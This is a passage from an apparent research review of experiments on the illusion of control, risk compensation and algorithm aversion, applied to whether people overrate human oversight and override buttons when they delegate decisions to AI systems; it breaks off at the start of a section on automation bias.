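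The last two experiments tested this by asking some people for their estimates before they had a box. The researchers then compared estimates for the box each person considered most likely to win. If choosing creates an illusion, the estimate for this box should be highest among people who have just chosen. In the first experiment it averaged 39.9 per cent before any selection, 38.4 per cent after a choice and 39.7 per cent after a random assignment. In the second the figures were 38.0, 37.3 and 40.6 per cent. Choosing did not raise the estimate in either experiment. However, 33 and 26 per cent of people in the two experiments falsely believed that the boxes had unequal chances, despite being told the chances were equal.

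In *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?*, Monson, James and colleagues (2024) repeated the final experiment with 3,064 people on a different online platform. The share who gave the boxes unequal chances was 22.0 per cent among people who chose a box, 22.2 per cent among people assigned one and 20.7 per cent among people who had not yet received one. By their calculation, the data comparing the first two groups were 50 times as probable if choice had no effect as if it had one. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about fate, horoscopes and lucky numbers were much more likely to hold these false beliefs, as were gamblers with more symptoms of problem gambling.

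Clark and Wohl agree that the act of choosing changes very little, but ask whether the experiments test a straw man. Real lottery players often choose family birthdays because they already consider those numbers special. On this view, the interesting illusion is the belief that the game involves more than chance, and choice is one of several things that can amplify it. Klusowski and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test competition, familiarity or active involvement. Monson and colleagues add that their task, a single guess, demanded little engagement, so choice might matter more in a longer or more absorbing task.

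If choices mostly reveal beliefs that people already hold, delegators' choices may do the same. Delegators who believe in human oversight will prefer systems with an approval step and report feeling safe with them. Those reports would not show that the approval step made them feel safe, or that removing it would correct their belief.

### Overestimating and underestimating control

Langer's games, and most of the experiments that followed, gave players no control over the outcome. *Keeping the illusion of control under control* (Gino, Sharek and Moore, 2011) also examined situations where people have a lot of control. Collins (2016), in the blog post *The illusion of the illusion of control*, describes a task in which clicking a mouse changed the colour of a screen 0, 15, 85 or 100 per cent of the time. People with 0 or 15 per cent control overestimated how much they had, people with 85 per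 cent underestimated it, and only those with complete control judged it accurately.

Gino and colleagues explain both errors by saying that people make imperfect estimates of their control. Someone who is unsure may sensibly mix what they have observed with a prior guess. If *w* is the weight they give to their observations, then

estimate = w × observed control + (1 − w) × prior guess

Suppose the prior guess is 50 per cent and *w* is 0.8. People with no control will estimate 10 per cent, those with 15 per cent control will estimate 22 per cent, and those with 85 per cent will estimate 78 per cent. Estimates regress to the middle of the scale even if people have no wish to feel in control. The effect weakens as the evidence gets clearer. When every click works, people have little uncertainty, so *w* should be close to 1, which fits the accurate answers from people with complete control.

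The ends of the scale add to the effect, because answers can't go below zero and any mistake by someone with no control must therefore be an overestimate. If half the players correctly answer 0 and the rest guess anywhere between 0 and 20, the average answer will be about 5. Experiments that test only people without control will therefore find an illusion of control, even if people make careless errors in both directions everywhere else on the scale. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy make a similar argument about confidence, that imperfect information leads people to overestimate themselves in some cases and underestimate themselves in others.

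There is reason for caution about the 2011 data, because Gino has since faced allegations of fabricating data in other papers, which Gino denies. On the Many Co-Authors page about *Keeping The Illusion Of Control Under Control*, Moore says that Gino handled all of the paper's data files. Moore also reports that a preregistered replication of the second of its three studies largely reproduced the original result, so the main pattern doesn't rest on the original data alone.

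Regression to the middle cannot by itself explain a serious misjudgment of human oversight. In the worked example of the decision to delegate, overseers caught 30 per cent of errors and the delegator believed they caught 90 per cent. If the delegator had used the same rule as the mouse-clicker, with a prior guess of 50 per cent and a *w* of 0.8, the estimate would have been 34 per cent and the delegator would have refused to delegate. But a delegator who has heard that trained staff review every decision might start from 95 per cent, and might give observations a weight of only 0.2 because few errors have come to light. The same rule would then give an estimate of 82 per cent, which is above the break-even rate of 70 per cent.

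### From lotteries to overseeing a machine

Lottery experiments can show whether people see control where none exists. Overseers of AI usually have some control, so they are more like poker players. Clark and Wohl point out that poker players tend to overrate their skill, but that their belief in it is not wholly illusory because skill does affect the result. Overseers can likewise misjudge how much control they have. Gino and colleagues' results suggest that people will tend to overrate weak oversight and underrate strong oversight, so an institution cannot correct for the error by always lowering its estimates of control.

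The "stopper" button on some slot machines is a closer parallel to an override that does nothing. It brakes the reels, but the machine has already determined the result when they start to spin. Clark and Wohl say that many gamblers who use the button nevertheless feel strongly that they caused a win. They also describe an experiment in which patients with panic disorder breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, which can cause intense anxiety. Patients who had a dial that would supposedly reduce the carbon dioxide felt less anxious and had fewer panic symptoms, even though the dial did nothing.

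Those patients believed in the dial because the experimenters had told them it worked. A delegator who relies on a supplier's promise that operators can stop the system at any time may be in the same position. If the promise is false, the delegator has an illusion of control caused by false information rather than by a bias in judging chance. The finding that choice does not produce an illusion of control in lotteries is weak evidence of how people respond to such assurances. It also doesn't establish why people are more willing to use an algorithm when they can adjust its forecasts slightly, as Dietvorst and colleagues found, since they may just like having a say.

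The stakes also differ. Klusowski and colleagues offered a prize of only 20 cents in their first two studies because earlier research suggested that the illusion was more likely when little money was involved. If so, the illusion might be even weaker among people deciding about weapons or large financial trades. But a gambler sees the result of each bet within seconds, while a delegator may wait years for a serious failure.

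Participants in the lottery experiments also answer questions only about their own tickets, not about how well others will perform. A direct test would compare the share of planted errors that overseers stop with the share that delegators estimate they will stop.

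## Experiments on whether feeling in control leads people to take more risk

People can overestimate their control and still behave cautiously. A bank might overestimate how well its fraud analysts can oversee an AI but delegate no more than it otherwise would, because costs or regulators determine how much it delegates. A false sense of control makes delegation more dangerous only if it lowers people's estimates of risk or makes them accept more risk.

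### Fear of uncontrollable risks

Many people feel safer driving than flying, although driving is much more dangerous. In *Misplaced Confidences* (2013), Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein suggest that drivers think about the risks they can control and overlook those they can't, such as other drivers.

*Perception of Risk* (1987), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, drew on surveys in which people rated many hazards on qualities such as how controllable and how deadly they were. Hazards that people saw as uncontrollable also tended to seem catastrophic, fatal and unfair in whom they harmed, a cluster of qualities Slovic called "dread risk". People judged hazards high in dread, such as nuclear power, to be the riskiest, and these were the ones they most wanted governments to regulate.

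Slovic's finding doesn't isolate the effect of control. People may fear nuclear power because an accident could kill thousands, whether or not they feel able to prevent one. Sokolowska and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, asked 382 people about 24 activities and found the same structure in the average ratings, but only modest support for it in individual ratings. Individuals did very strongly tend to rate an activity as less risky if they thought it more beneficial. Someone enthusiastic about an AI system may therefore see it as less risky, whatever they think of its overseers.

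### Optimism about one's own risk

Optimistic bias is the tendency to think that bad events are less likely to happen to oneself than to other people. Klein and Helweg-Larsen (2002) pooled 27 samples in *Perceived Control and the Optimistic Bias* and found that people who perceived more control over an event showed more of this bias. The strength of the link varied with nationality, whether participants were students, and how researchers measured optimism. Helweg-Larsen writes in *Overview of Moderators*, a summary of this research, that perceived control seems mainly to change people's estimates of their own risk, not their estimates of the average person's.

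A survey of about 8,700 people during the COVID-19 pandemic fits this pattern. Respondents thought they had a fair amount of control over whether they caught the disease but little over how ill it would make them. They were also more optimistic about avoiding infection (0.80 standard deviations) than about avoiding severe illness (0.35). According to *Comparative Optimism, Self-Superiority, Egocentric Impact Perception and Health Information Seeking*, the difference in perceived control explained only part of that gap.

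These results may not show a bias. *Unrealistic comparative optimism* (Harris, de Molière and colleagues, 2017) imagines people who know whether they will get lung cancer and rate their risk from −3 (much less likely than average) to +3 (much more likely). The 6 per cent who will get the disease answer +3, and the other 94 per cent answer −1. The average is −0.76, which a researcher would normally read as optimism, although everyone answered sensibly.

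Non-smokers are right to put their risk of lung cancer below average, because the average includes smokers. Harris and colleagues argue that control should strengthen this statistical effect, because the more people can do about a risk, the more of them have good reason to think they are safer than most. In five studies that allowed for such effects, Harris and colleagues found no remaining optimism.

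Both sides can accept that people rate their own risk lower when they see it as controllable, but they disagree about whether this is a mistake. A bank may likewise be right to think its AI agents are safer than its competitors' because its analysts review every rule. A survey of banks could show that it is wrong only by measuring how many errors each bank's analysts catch.

### Control over publishing personal information

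Experiments can avoid this problem by changing how much control people have and observing what they do. Brandimarte and colleagues did this to study students' willingness to reveal personal information. They distinguished control over releasing information from control over who sees it and how they use it. Someone who posts an embarrassing photograph chooses whether to release it, but a friend can then copy it anywhere. Most of the harm comes from this later use, so the later use should matter more to the decision.

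In the first experiment, 132 students answered up to 40 questions for a new campus networking site, some of them intrusive. The researchers told 67 students that the site would publish a profile containing their answers. They told the other 65 that it would publish only half of the profiles, chosen at random. Random selection took away some of the students' control over publication, but it also halved the chance that anyone would see their answers. Students still answered only 61.5 per cent of the intrusive questions under random selection, compared with 80.8 per cent when publication was certain, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations.

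The lottery also halved any benefit of having a profile. However, if it cut benefits and risks equally, students had reason to skip more questions only if replying was no longer worth the effort. Students making less effort would have written shorter answers to the open-ended questions, but Brandimarte and colleagues found no significant difference in length. They also found that the lottery reduced answers to intrusive questions the most, which suggests that students were protecting themselves. Some may have distrusted a website that published profiles at random.

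The second experiment, with 200 students, also varied whether students expected only other students to see the site or faculty as well. When a lottery decided publication, adding faculty made students clearly less willing to answer intrusive questions. When publication was certain, the drop was smaller and at most barely significant (the published test statistic and p-value for this comparison do not match). Students also reported more concern about privacy when a lottery decided publication and only students could see the site than when publication was certain and faculty could see it too. Control over release seems to have made students pay less attention to who would read their answers.

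The third experiment increased participants' control over publication. Brandimarte and colleagues asked 134 students ten yes-or-no questions about behaviour such as stealing and drug use, and said they planned to publish the anonymous answers in a research bulletin. One group read that answering a question gave permission to publish the answer, so they could keep an answer private only by skipping the question. In other groups, answers stayed private unless the students ticked a box allowing publication.

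Students with boxes to tick published much more than students without them. The table shows the difference in disclosure rates, in percentage points, before and after the researchers adjusted for the students' stated worry about privacy.

| Boxes offered | Extra disclosure | After adjusting for privacy concern |
|---|---|---|
| One for all ten answers | 25 | 22 |
| One for each answer | 36 | 30 |
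| One for all ten answers, plus one each for age, gender and country of birth | 24 | 18 |

Every student given a single box covering all the answers ticked it. Everyone asked about age, gender and country of birth agreed to publish all three, although these details made them much easier to identify. The last column suggests that feeling less worried explains only an eighth to a quarter of the extra disclosure. The boxes may also have worked in other ways, such as making publication seem normal or signalling that the researchers could be trusted.

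A delegator with an approval button is in a similar position to these students. A commander can decide whether a strike goes ahead, just as a student could decide whether to publish an answer, but neither can control what follows. If the commander behaves like the students, requiring approval for each strike could make the commander willing to allow more strikes, or strikes on less certain targets. It could also make the commander pay less attention to what happens when an approved strike hits the wrong building.

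The parallel is limited because the students' boxes worked exactly as described, while an overseer's veto may come too late. The students also risked only their own embarrassment, and Brandimarte and colleagues acknowledge that no objective standard shows whether anyone revealed too much. Still, the experiments show that people can respond strongly to control over the first step and weakly, or in the wrong direction, to changes in the danger that follows.

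### Driving and being driven

Evidence from driving is weaker. Horswill and McKenna (1999), in *The effect of perceived control on risk taking*, showed 96 drivers video simulations of traffic and told half to imagine they were driving and half to imagine they were passengers. Those who imagined driving chose significantly faster speeds, but the groups did not differ significantly in how closely they would follow another car, which gaps in traffic they would accept or when they would overtake.

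With four independent measures, the chance that at least one would look significant by luck alone is about 19 per cent. Even if the difference in speed is real, it need not come from an illusion. Passengers have good reason to want a slower car, because they depend on someone else to react to a hazard, while drivers can brake as soon as they see one.

Hammond and Horswill, in *The influence of desire for control on drivers' risk-taking behaviour*, found that drivers with a strong desire for control chose faster speeds and smaller gaps. However, these drivers may differ from others in many ways, including how much they like speed. *The role of control in risk perception on rural roads* compared 13 people who drove a 180-kilometre route on real roads, 10 who rode it as passengers and 14 who watched videos of it. Drivers gave the lowest risk ratings and video watchers the highest. With groups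 this small, a few unusually nervous people could have caused much of the difference.

### Bets and investments

In gambling experiments, people often want control but don't take more risk when they get it. *Click’n’Roll* describes a 2010 experiment by Charness and Gneezy in which people chose how much money to bet on the roll of a die. When the choice of who rolled was free, 68 per cent wanted to roll the die themselves, but only 9 per cent did when rolling it cost 5 per cent of their money. People who wanted to roll the die bet no more than people who didn't.

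In a 2011 experiment by Li, also described there, some people paid to avoid choosing the numbers in a lottery. Fewer than 5 per cent believed control would improve their chances, even among those who chose it. People may just enjoy rolling a die, so a preference for control is poor evidence that they expect it to help.

In *Click'n'Roll*, Filippin and Crosetto tested whether control affects risk-taking. Each of 331 players saw 100 boxes, one of which held a bomb, and earned 10 euro cents for every box collected. Players whose boxes included the bomb lost everything. Normally the computer collected boxes until the player stopped it, and an experimenter then rolled dice to place the bomb. Some players rolled the dice themselves, some had extra time to get used to the dice first, and others clicked to collect each box.

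Players in the normal version took 49.2 boxes on average. Those who rolled the dice took 50.3, those with extra time took 49.2 and those who clicked took 47.1. None of these differences is significant, and players' estimates of their chance of winning were almost identical across the groups. Rolling the dice probably didn't raise the average by more than about five boxes, but a smaller increase is possible.

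Another investment experiment did find an effect. Participants in *Illusion of control as a source of poor diversification* (2009) divided money between two risky lotteries and a safe option, and put too much into the lottery whose outcome they determined themselves. The effect was stronger when they could choose which lottery to control, and weaker when the experimenter offered a well-diversified portfolio as the default. In Fellner-Röhling's 2004 draft, which describes participants rolling a die, the effect disappeared with experience. Participants could favour one lottery over the other without wanting more risk overall, although putting more money into one lottery makes the total return less predictable.

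The gamblers may have responded less than the students in the privacy experiments because they knew the odds. Someone who knows that 49 boxes carry a 49 per cent chance of losing everything has little reason to judge the risk differently because they feel in control. Nobody told the students how likely their answers were to embarrass them. People deciding whether to delegate seldom know the odds either, so their position is closer to the students', though no experiment has yet compared the two kinds of decision directly.

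### Seat belts and risk compensation

Researchers have argued about risk compensation outside the laboratory since 1975, when the economist Sam Peltzman proposed that people in safer cars would drive less carefully. If seat belts make drivers more reckless, pedestrians and cyclists should die more often, since they face the extra danger without the protection. Brandimarte and colleagues presented their privacy results as a similar effect, and cited research suggesting that belts had increased these deaths.

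There is some direct evidence that seat belts change how people drive. *Does feeling safe make us more reckless*, a researcher's article in ISHN, describes a Dutch experiment in which people who habitually refused to wear belts put them on at the experimenter's request. They then drove faster, followed other cars more closely and braked later than they had without belts. Seat-belt laws are meant to change the behaviour of this sort of driver.

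Evidence on traffic deaths is mostly reassuring. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, Cohen and Einav (2003) used data from across the United States and found that wearing seat belts reduced deaths, but by significantly less than the government had estimated. They found no significant evidence that drivers compensated for wearing belts by driving less carefully. The government's estimate may have been too high for other reasons, for example if people who already wore belts were more careful drivers.

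Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced these results and extended the data to 2019. Laws that let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths among people in vehicles by 5 to 9 per cent. Deaths among pedestrians and cyclists did not change significantly in the main analyses, but they rose in some alternative ones. These included three of the four analyses that gave more weight to populous states, in which the rise followed a switch from weaker laws to stricter ones. Counting pedestrian and cyclist deaths would also miss reckless driving that endangers only people in cars.

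Benedettini and Nicita (2011) report much stronger compensation in Italy after a new law gave drivers penalty points for traffic offences. Seat-belt offences fell by 68 per cent, while other offences changed little or not at all. They argue that drivers complied with the easiest rule and then, feeling protected, took more risks by speeding dangerously and driving drunk. Road accidents still fell by 10 per cent, but the law changed the penalties for several offences at once, so it is hard to know how much of that fall was due to seat belts.

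The evidence suggests that by taking more risk, people often offset some of the safety they gain, but seldom all of it. Suppose a seat belt halves a driver's chance of dying in a crash, but the driver then drives less carefully and crashes 20 per cent more often. The driver's risk of death still falls by 40 per cent, and crashes would have to double to cancel the benefit. Pedestrians, whom the belt does not protect, would face 20 per cent more danger.

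This partial offset is less reassuring when people delegate to AI. A seat belt still protects a driver who has become careless, but an approval step that overseers cannot use in time provides no safety benefit to offset the extra risk.

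## Experiments on when people hand decisions to algorithms

People are much more willing to use an algorithm if they can change its output, even if only slightly. The best-known evidence comes from *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who wanted to get people to use statistical models. These models usually forecast better than people do, but people tend to abandon them after seeing them make a mistake. The working paper reported four experiments, and the 2018 journal article reported three.

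### Forecasts that people can adjust

In the first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted how 20 real American high-school students had ranked in a maths test. They saw nine facts about each student and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They knew that a statistical model using the same facts was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. Before they began, most of them had to choose between using the model's forecasts and making their own without seeing the model's.

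Among people who could not change the model's forecasts, 32 per cent chose to use it. The share was 76 per cent among people who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73 per cent among those who could overrule the model on 10 of the 20 students. Two online experiments, with 1,040 and 816 people, had similar results. In one, people ranked US states by number of air passengers, and in the other they predicted test scores again. The last column of the table gives the average change made by people who chose the model. For those who could overrule half of the forecasts, it covers only that half.

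| Task | Changes allowed | Chose the model | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores, laboratory | None | 32% | – |
| | Up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 4.7 percentiles |
| | Any change to half | 73% | 10.6 percentiles |
| Air passengers, online | None | 47% | – |
| | Up to 5 ranks | 75% | 1.8 ranks |
| | Any change to half | 77% | 4.2 ranks |
| Test scores, online | None | 47% | – |
| | Up to 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 percentiles |
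| | Up to 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 percentiles |
| | Up to 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 percentiles |

Reducing how far people could adjust the model's forecasts from 10 percentiles to 2 did not significantly change how many chose to use the model. The journal version of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* interprets this as a desire for some control, but not for greater control.

An allowance of 2 percentiles gives very little actual control. Someone who moved every forecast by 2 percentiles in the right direction would cut the model's average error from 17.5 to 15.5 percentiles. The bonus dropped in steps, one for every 5 percentiles of average error, so either error would have earned the same 20 cents. Perfect adjustments would have raised the bonus only if the model's average error on those 20 students was just above one of the steps.

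The option to adjust still improved people's forecasts in both test-score experiments, mainly because fewer people rejected the model. In a further experiment, people who relied on their own judgment in the second round were wrong by 24.5 percentiles on average, compared with 18.2 for those who used the model unchanged and 17.9 for those who could adjust it by up to 10 percentiles. Given these errors, raising the share of people who use the model from 47 to 71 per cent would cut the overall average error from about 21.5 to 19.8 percentiles. Nominal control can therefore help by persuading people to accept a better system, even if they add almost nothing to it.

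But the benefit depends on the model being better than the people. If it were worse, persuading more people to use it would make their forecasts less accurate. Dietvorst and colleagues say they can't be sure that people would use a much less accurate model. The kind of control matters too. In the air-passenger experiment, many more people chose the model when they could overrule half of its forecasts than when they could change nothing. But they made such large changes that they did no better overall than the people who could change nothing.

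### Liking control and overestimating it

After each of these three experiments, participants rated their confidence in the model and in themselves and estimated how far off each had been. Dietvorst and colleagues found no notable differences between the groups. If being able to adjust the model had made people overrate it or their own skill, their answers should have differed from those of people who couldn't adjust it. People may therefore have chosen the adjustable model because they like having a say. That would fit the lottery experiments by Klusowski and colleagues, in which choosing an option did not make people think it more likely to win.

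The ratings can't settle the matter because the researchers did not ask people how much they expected their adjustments to help, and they collected the ratings only after 20 forecasts, by which time an early illusion might have faded. Some people may have seen the adjustments as insurance against large errors. Earlier research by the same team suggested that people think algorithms are better on average but liable to fail in particular cases. An adjustment of two percentiles would do little to correct a large error, but participants may not have worked that out.

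The fourth experiment looked more closely at satisfaction and beliefs. Half of its 818 participants had to accept the model's forecasts for ten students, while the rest could adjust them, either freely or by up to 10 percentiles. People who could adjust the forecasts were clearly more satisfied with the process, but not significantly more confident that it had performed well. Everyone then learned how large their errors had been. This made people who had been unable to adjust the forecasts less satisfied and less confident, but not those who could adjust them, even though their forecasts had been, if anything, slightly worse.

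Participants then chose a method for a second round. Of those who had been able to adjust the model, 30 per cent chose to use it without adjustments, compared with 12 per cent of those who had not. By the end, they also had more confidence in the model than in themselves, while those who had started without adjustments trusted themselves more. A period of nominal control may therefore make people more willing to give up control altogether. But Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation. In the first round, people who could adjust the model had to produce their own forecasts, while the others only looked at the model's. Producing forecasts may have shown them how hard the task was, which made them respect the model more.

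It matters whether people like control or overestimate it, because only overestimating it leads directly to bad delegation. In the model of the decision to delegate, *B* is the benefit of delegating and p(1 − c)L is the expected loss from errors that overseers miss. Let *V* be the value a person places on making the decision themselves, apart from any effect on the result. A person with accurate beliefs will delegate only if

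B − p(1 − c)L > V

Someone who likes control has a positive *V*, so they will refuse some systems that would benefit them but will never accept one that would harm them. For example, an investor who values picking shares at $80 a month will turn down an automated fund that would gain them $50 a month. If a veto makes giving up the choice feel like a loss of only $20 a month, the investor will accept, and will be $50 a month richer even if the veto does nothing. An investor who knew the fund would lose money would refuse it with or without the veto, but one who wrongly believed the veto would prevent the losses might accept.

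A preference for control can still lead people to pick a worse system. Someone might choose a poor system with a useless stop button over a good system without one.

There is independent evidence that *V* is often positive. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, found that a large majority of participants valued decision rights beyond their instrumental benefit. They suggest that this may explain why managers value power and why it is often so hard to move authority from one person to another. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025), in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, found that people delegated too little to both an AI agent and a human one, even when they knew the agents performed better. They were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human, so distrust of AI is unlikely to be the main reason. Neither result explains why an allowance of 2 percentiles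 would satisfy a preference for control.

### Replications

The main effect also appeared in a different task. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time. Participants could use a model whose predictions were off by 80 bikes on average. Of those who could not change its predictions, 51 per cent chose to use it, compared with 74 per cent of those who could adjust them by up to 50 bikes. The researchers preregistered the experiment, publicly recording their plans in advance.

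Some participants also saw graphs of how the model used each piece of information. The graphs made no significant difference. Of the people who saw them, 64 per cent chose the model, compared with 60 per cent of those who did not. People saw the graphs only once, before they knew they would have to choose, and may not have studied them. The experiment was also too small to detect a modest effect. Still, being able to change a prediction affected people's choices much more than seeing an explanation of how the model made it.

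Sixty-seven of the 68 participants who beat the model had access to its predictions, so some people evidently can improve on a model when they can see and change its output. But most could not, and even people who could change the predictions as much as they liked had an average error of 100 bikes, 20 more than the model's.

Another replication, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2023), only partly confirmed that people use a model more when they can change its results. Its experiments, run on two online platforms, also tested control over how the model was built. People used the model more if they could choose the algorithm that trained it, but not if they could change the information it used. Having control over both the model's building and its results did not increase use any further. This fits the idea that people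 want some control but gain little from more. It also means that institutions can't assume every form of participation will make people accept a system.

### Adjustments that miss the worst errors

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, used the test-score task again, but studied what people did with the power to adjust recommendations. Their 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, could not work alone and had to choose between recommendations from a statistical model and from another person. They knew that both were equally accurate on average. When the recommendation automatically became their answer, participants chose the model 66 per cent of the time. When they could adjust it, this rose by 7 percentage points. The rise may have been smaller than in the earlier experiments because participants could not reject advice altogether, and because most already preferred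 the model.

People who could adjust the recommendations were more confident in their answers, rating their confidence at 48 out of 100 compared with 41. But their answers were less accurate, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles instead of 17.4. Higher confidence with lower accuracy is closer to an illusion of control than anything in the earlier forecasting experiments, though the loss of accuracy was small and 48 out of 100 is still modest confidence.

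These participants changed 63 per cent of the recommendations, but they changed those with large errors less often and by smaller amounts. Sele and Chugunova counted a recommendation as a large error if it was wrong by at least 26 percentiles, which was true of about a quarter of them. Participants changed 60 per cent of these, compared with 64 per cent of the others. Their changes averaged 9.6 percentiles for large errors and 11.3 for smaller ones. Even if every change to a large error had been in the right direction, the remaining error would have averaged at least 16 percentiles.

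The task probably explains much of this. The model makes a large error when a student does far better or worse than their background suggests, and participants who saw only the nine facts the model used had no way to know when that would happen. They also received no feedback to learn from. Overseers with information that the system lacks could do better. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research on supply-chain companies in which experts' large adjustments to an algorithm's forecasts reduced errors, but their small adjustments did not.

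Participants in Zurich still strongly favoured human oversight in general. They rated how often a person should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always). The average answer was 75, and almost a third answered 100. They may not have realised that their own adjustments made the results worse, or they may have valued human oversight for reasons other than accuracy.

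### Decisions that people would like to avoid

People may be glad to hand over decisions that are a burden. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, tested this in two experiments with 5,639 people in total. Participants in the main version could give $5 to a charity that would provide one child with a mosquito net, or $7 to another that would provide seven children with vitamin A. When the decision was real, the researchers paid the donation for one participant in ten. Participants could also delegate the choice, some to an AI and others to another participant. Anyone who delegated had no veto and would never learn which charity got the money.

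In the first experiment, 17 per cent of people delegated the decision when they could give it to an AI, and 7 per cent when they could give it to a person. In the second, which had much broader samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 28 and 18 per cent. Some people will therefore delegate without even nominal control, although a clear majority still made the decision themselves. People delegated more often when they found the decision hard. In the second experiment, 41 per cent of those who called it very difficult delegated, compared with 17 per cent of those who called it very easy.

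In the formula, *V* can be negative when a decision is unpleasant. A delegator may then accept a harmful system even with accurate beliefs about it, because avoiding the decision matters more to them than the expected loss.

Their beliefs may not be accurate either. In the second experiment, some participants faced a real decision and others an imaginary one. People who could delegate to an AI rated its ability to make such decisions at 2.81 out of 5 when the decision was real and 2.63 when it was imaginary. People who could delegate only to another person rated AI at 2.47 in both cases. Hüholt and Szech argue that people who want to escape responsibility persuade themselves that AI is good at the task. The difference between real and imaginary decisions is small (0.17 standard deviations), and participants gave their ratings after deciding whether to delegate, so some may have been justifying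 their choice.

The reasons people gave in the first experiment are open to both readings. Of those who delegated to the AI, 44 per cent said that it would make a better decision, and 19 per cent said that they wanted to hand over responsibility. Of those who delegated to a person, 4 per cent expected a better decision and 44 per cent wanted to hand over responsibility. The participants knew nothing about how the AI worked, so they had little basis for thinking it would decide better. If people who delegate in institutions reason the same way, their confidence in a system may come partly from wanting to use it.

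### Control in other people's hands

In most of these experiments, the person who decides whether to use the system also holds any power to change its output. Institutional delegators usually rely on other people to do the checking. Zysk, Markus and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control*, examined how such checking affects the use of AI advice. They asked 181 people to rate three fictional job applicants, showed them an AI system's recommendation for each and let them revise their ratings. They measured how far people moved towards the advice:

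weight of advice = (final rating − first rating) / (advice − first rating)

Someone who first gives an applicant 60 points, sees a recommendation of 80 and settles on 66 has a weight of advice of 0.3. The average weight was 0.06 for people who only received the recommendations. It was 0.30 for people who could first set the system's priorities, such as how much work experience should count, and 0.25 for people who believed a colleague had used the AI to produce the advice. It was highest, at 0.33, for people who believed an experienced colleague had verified the AI's recommendations.

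Only verification made a significant difference by the researchers' strict standard. But the two results, 0.30 and 0.33, are too close to suggest that verification works better than setting the priorities oneself.

None of this control was real. Everyone saw the same prepared recommendations, the settings did not change them, and the colleague did not exist. A sentence about verification was enough to make people follow the advice more closely. A supplier's empty promise might reassure a delegator in the same way.

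Citizens have even less direct control over the systems their governments use. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) had 1,198 people in the United Kingdom read about tax administration, welfare claims and bail decisions. Some descriptions showed officials doing the work, and others showed AI doing routine parts of it efficiently. The descriptions of efficient AI raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but also raised people's sense of losing control from 4.14 to about 4.5 on a seven-point scale.

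Other versions described the benefits but also warned that the government might become dependent on AI, that people might be unable to challenge its decisions, or that nobody could easily see how it reached them. The sense of lost control then rose to about 5.4, and trust fell below the level for human officials. Between 66 and 71 per cent of respondents wanted the government to use less AI.

All three warnings concern limits on actual control, and people responded strongly to them. The forecasters barely responded when their power to adjust shrank to a fifth, but they would have had to work out for themselves how little that power was worth. Telling delegators plainly what an override can achieve might therefore change their minds even if shrinking the override would not. The survey is only indirect evidence of this, because it measured the attitudes of citizens who weren't making the decision,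 right after they read about one of the risks.

### Blame when a person could have taken over

An override also affects who gets the blame. *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, 2024) reports that people want autonomous machines to have a manual mode that lets a person take control. But its mere existence leads observers to blame the person more when the AI makes a mistake. *The Illusion of Control*, an American Council on Science and Health article about this research, adds that a manual mode reduces the blame on the manufacturer and the AI, and makes observers more inclined to believe that the person caused the accident.

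A manufacturer therefore has a reason to include a manual mode even if no one could use it in time. Users who like control will want one, but users who delegate to escape responsibility are better off without it, because they can be blamed for not using it. Institutions can avoid this tradeoff by giving the override to someone else. A bank's managers, for example, can reassure themselves and their regulators by giving junior staff the power to stop any transaction, and the staff can then be blamed if one goes wrong.

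### Larger stakes and systems that act

The stakes in these experiments were small. The first paid a bonus of up to $5 for accurate forecasts, and the one in Zurich paid up to 15 Swiss francs. Larger stakes might make people think harder about what an override can do, but they might also make people more reluctant to give one up. The experiments also tested individuals, while an institution's decision may depend on a committee, a budget or a competitor's plans, so even a strong personal preference for control might have little effect on what the institution does.

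Most of the systems in these experiments were forecasting tools or advisers. A forecaster sees a number, can consider it for as long as they like, and can be sure that any permitted change will take effect. The experiments therefore don't test most of the ways an override can fail. Someone who likes having a say over a forecast might also like having a stop button for an AI agent, but the button could give them far less control than it appears to.

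An experiment with a more recent kind of AI suggests that people at least intend to check its work. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) showed 56 students in Milan seven short videos, each with a question and an answer that supposedly came from an AI. After each video, students said whether and how they would use the AI to summarise a similar one. They chose to use it and check the output in 59 per cent of cases, to do without it in 29 per cent and to delegate fully in 12 per cent. When they gave the AI the highest possible trust rating, they still chose to check its output in 37 of 64 cases.

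Students became somewhat more willing to delegate over the seven tasks, even after the researchers controlled for changes in trust. The sample was small, and because some students saw the videos in a fixed order, differences between the videos may explain part of the trend. The students also only said what they would do next time, and it is easier to promise to check an AI's summary than to watch the video and check it properly.

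## Experiments on how well people oversee AI advice

The students in Milan mostly said they would check an AI's work before using it. In other experiments, researchers plant errors in a system's advice and count how many of the errors participants correct. Because the researchers know which advice is wrong, these experiments come closest to measuring a catch rate.

### Errors of omission and commission

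Automation bias can lead to errors of omission (missing a problem because the system gave no warning) and errors of commission (following wrong advice).

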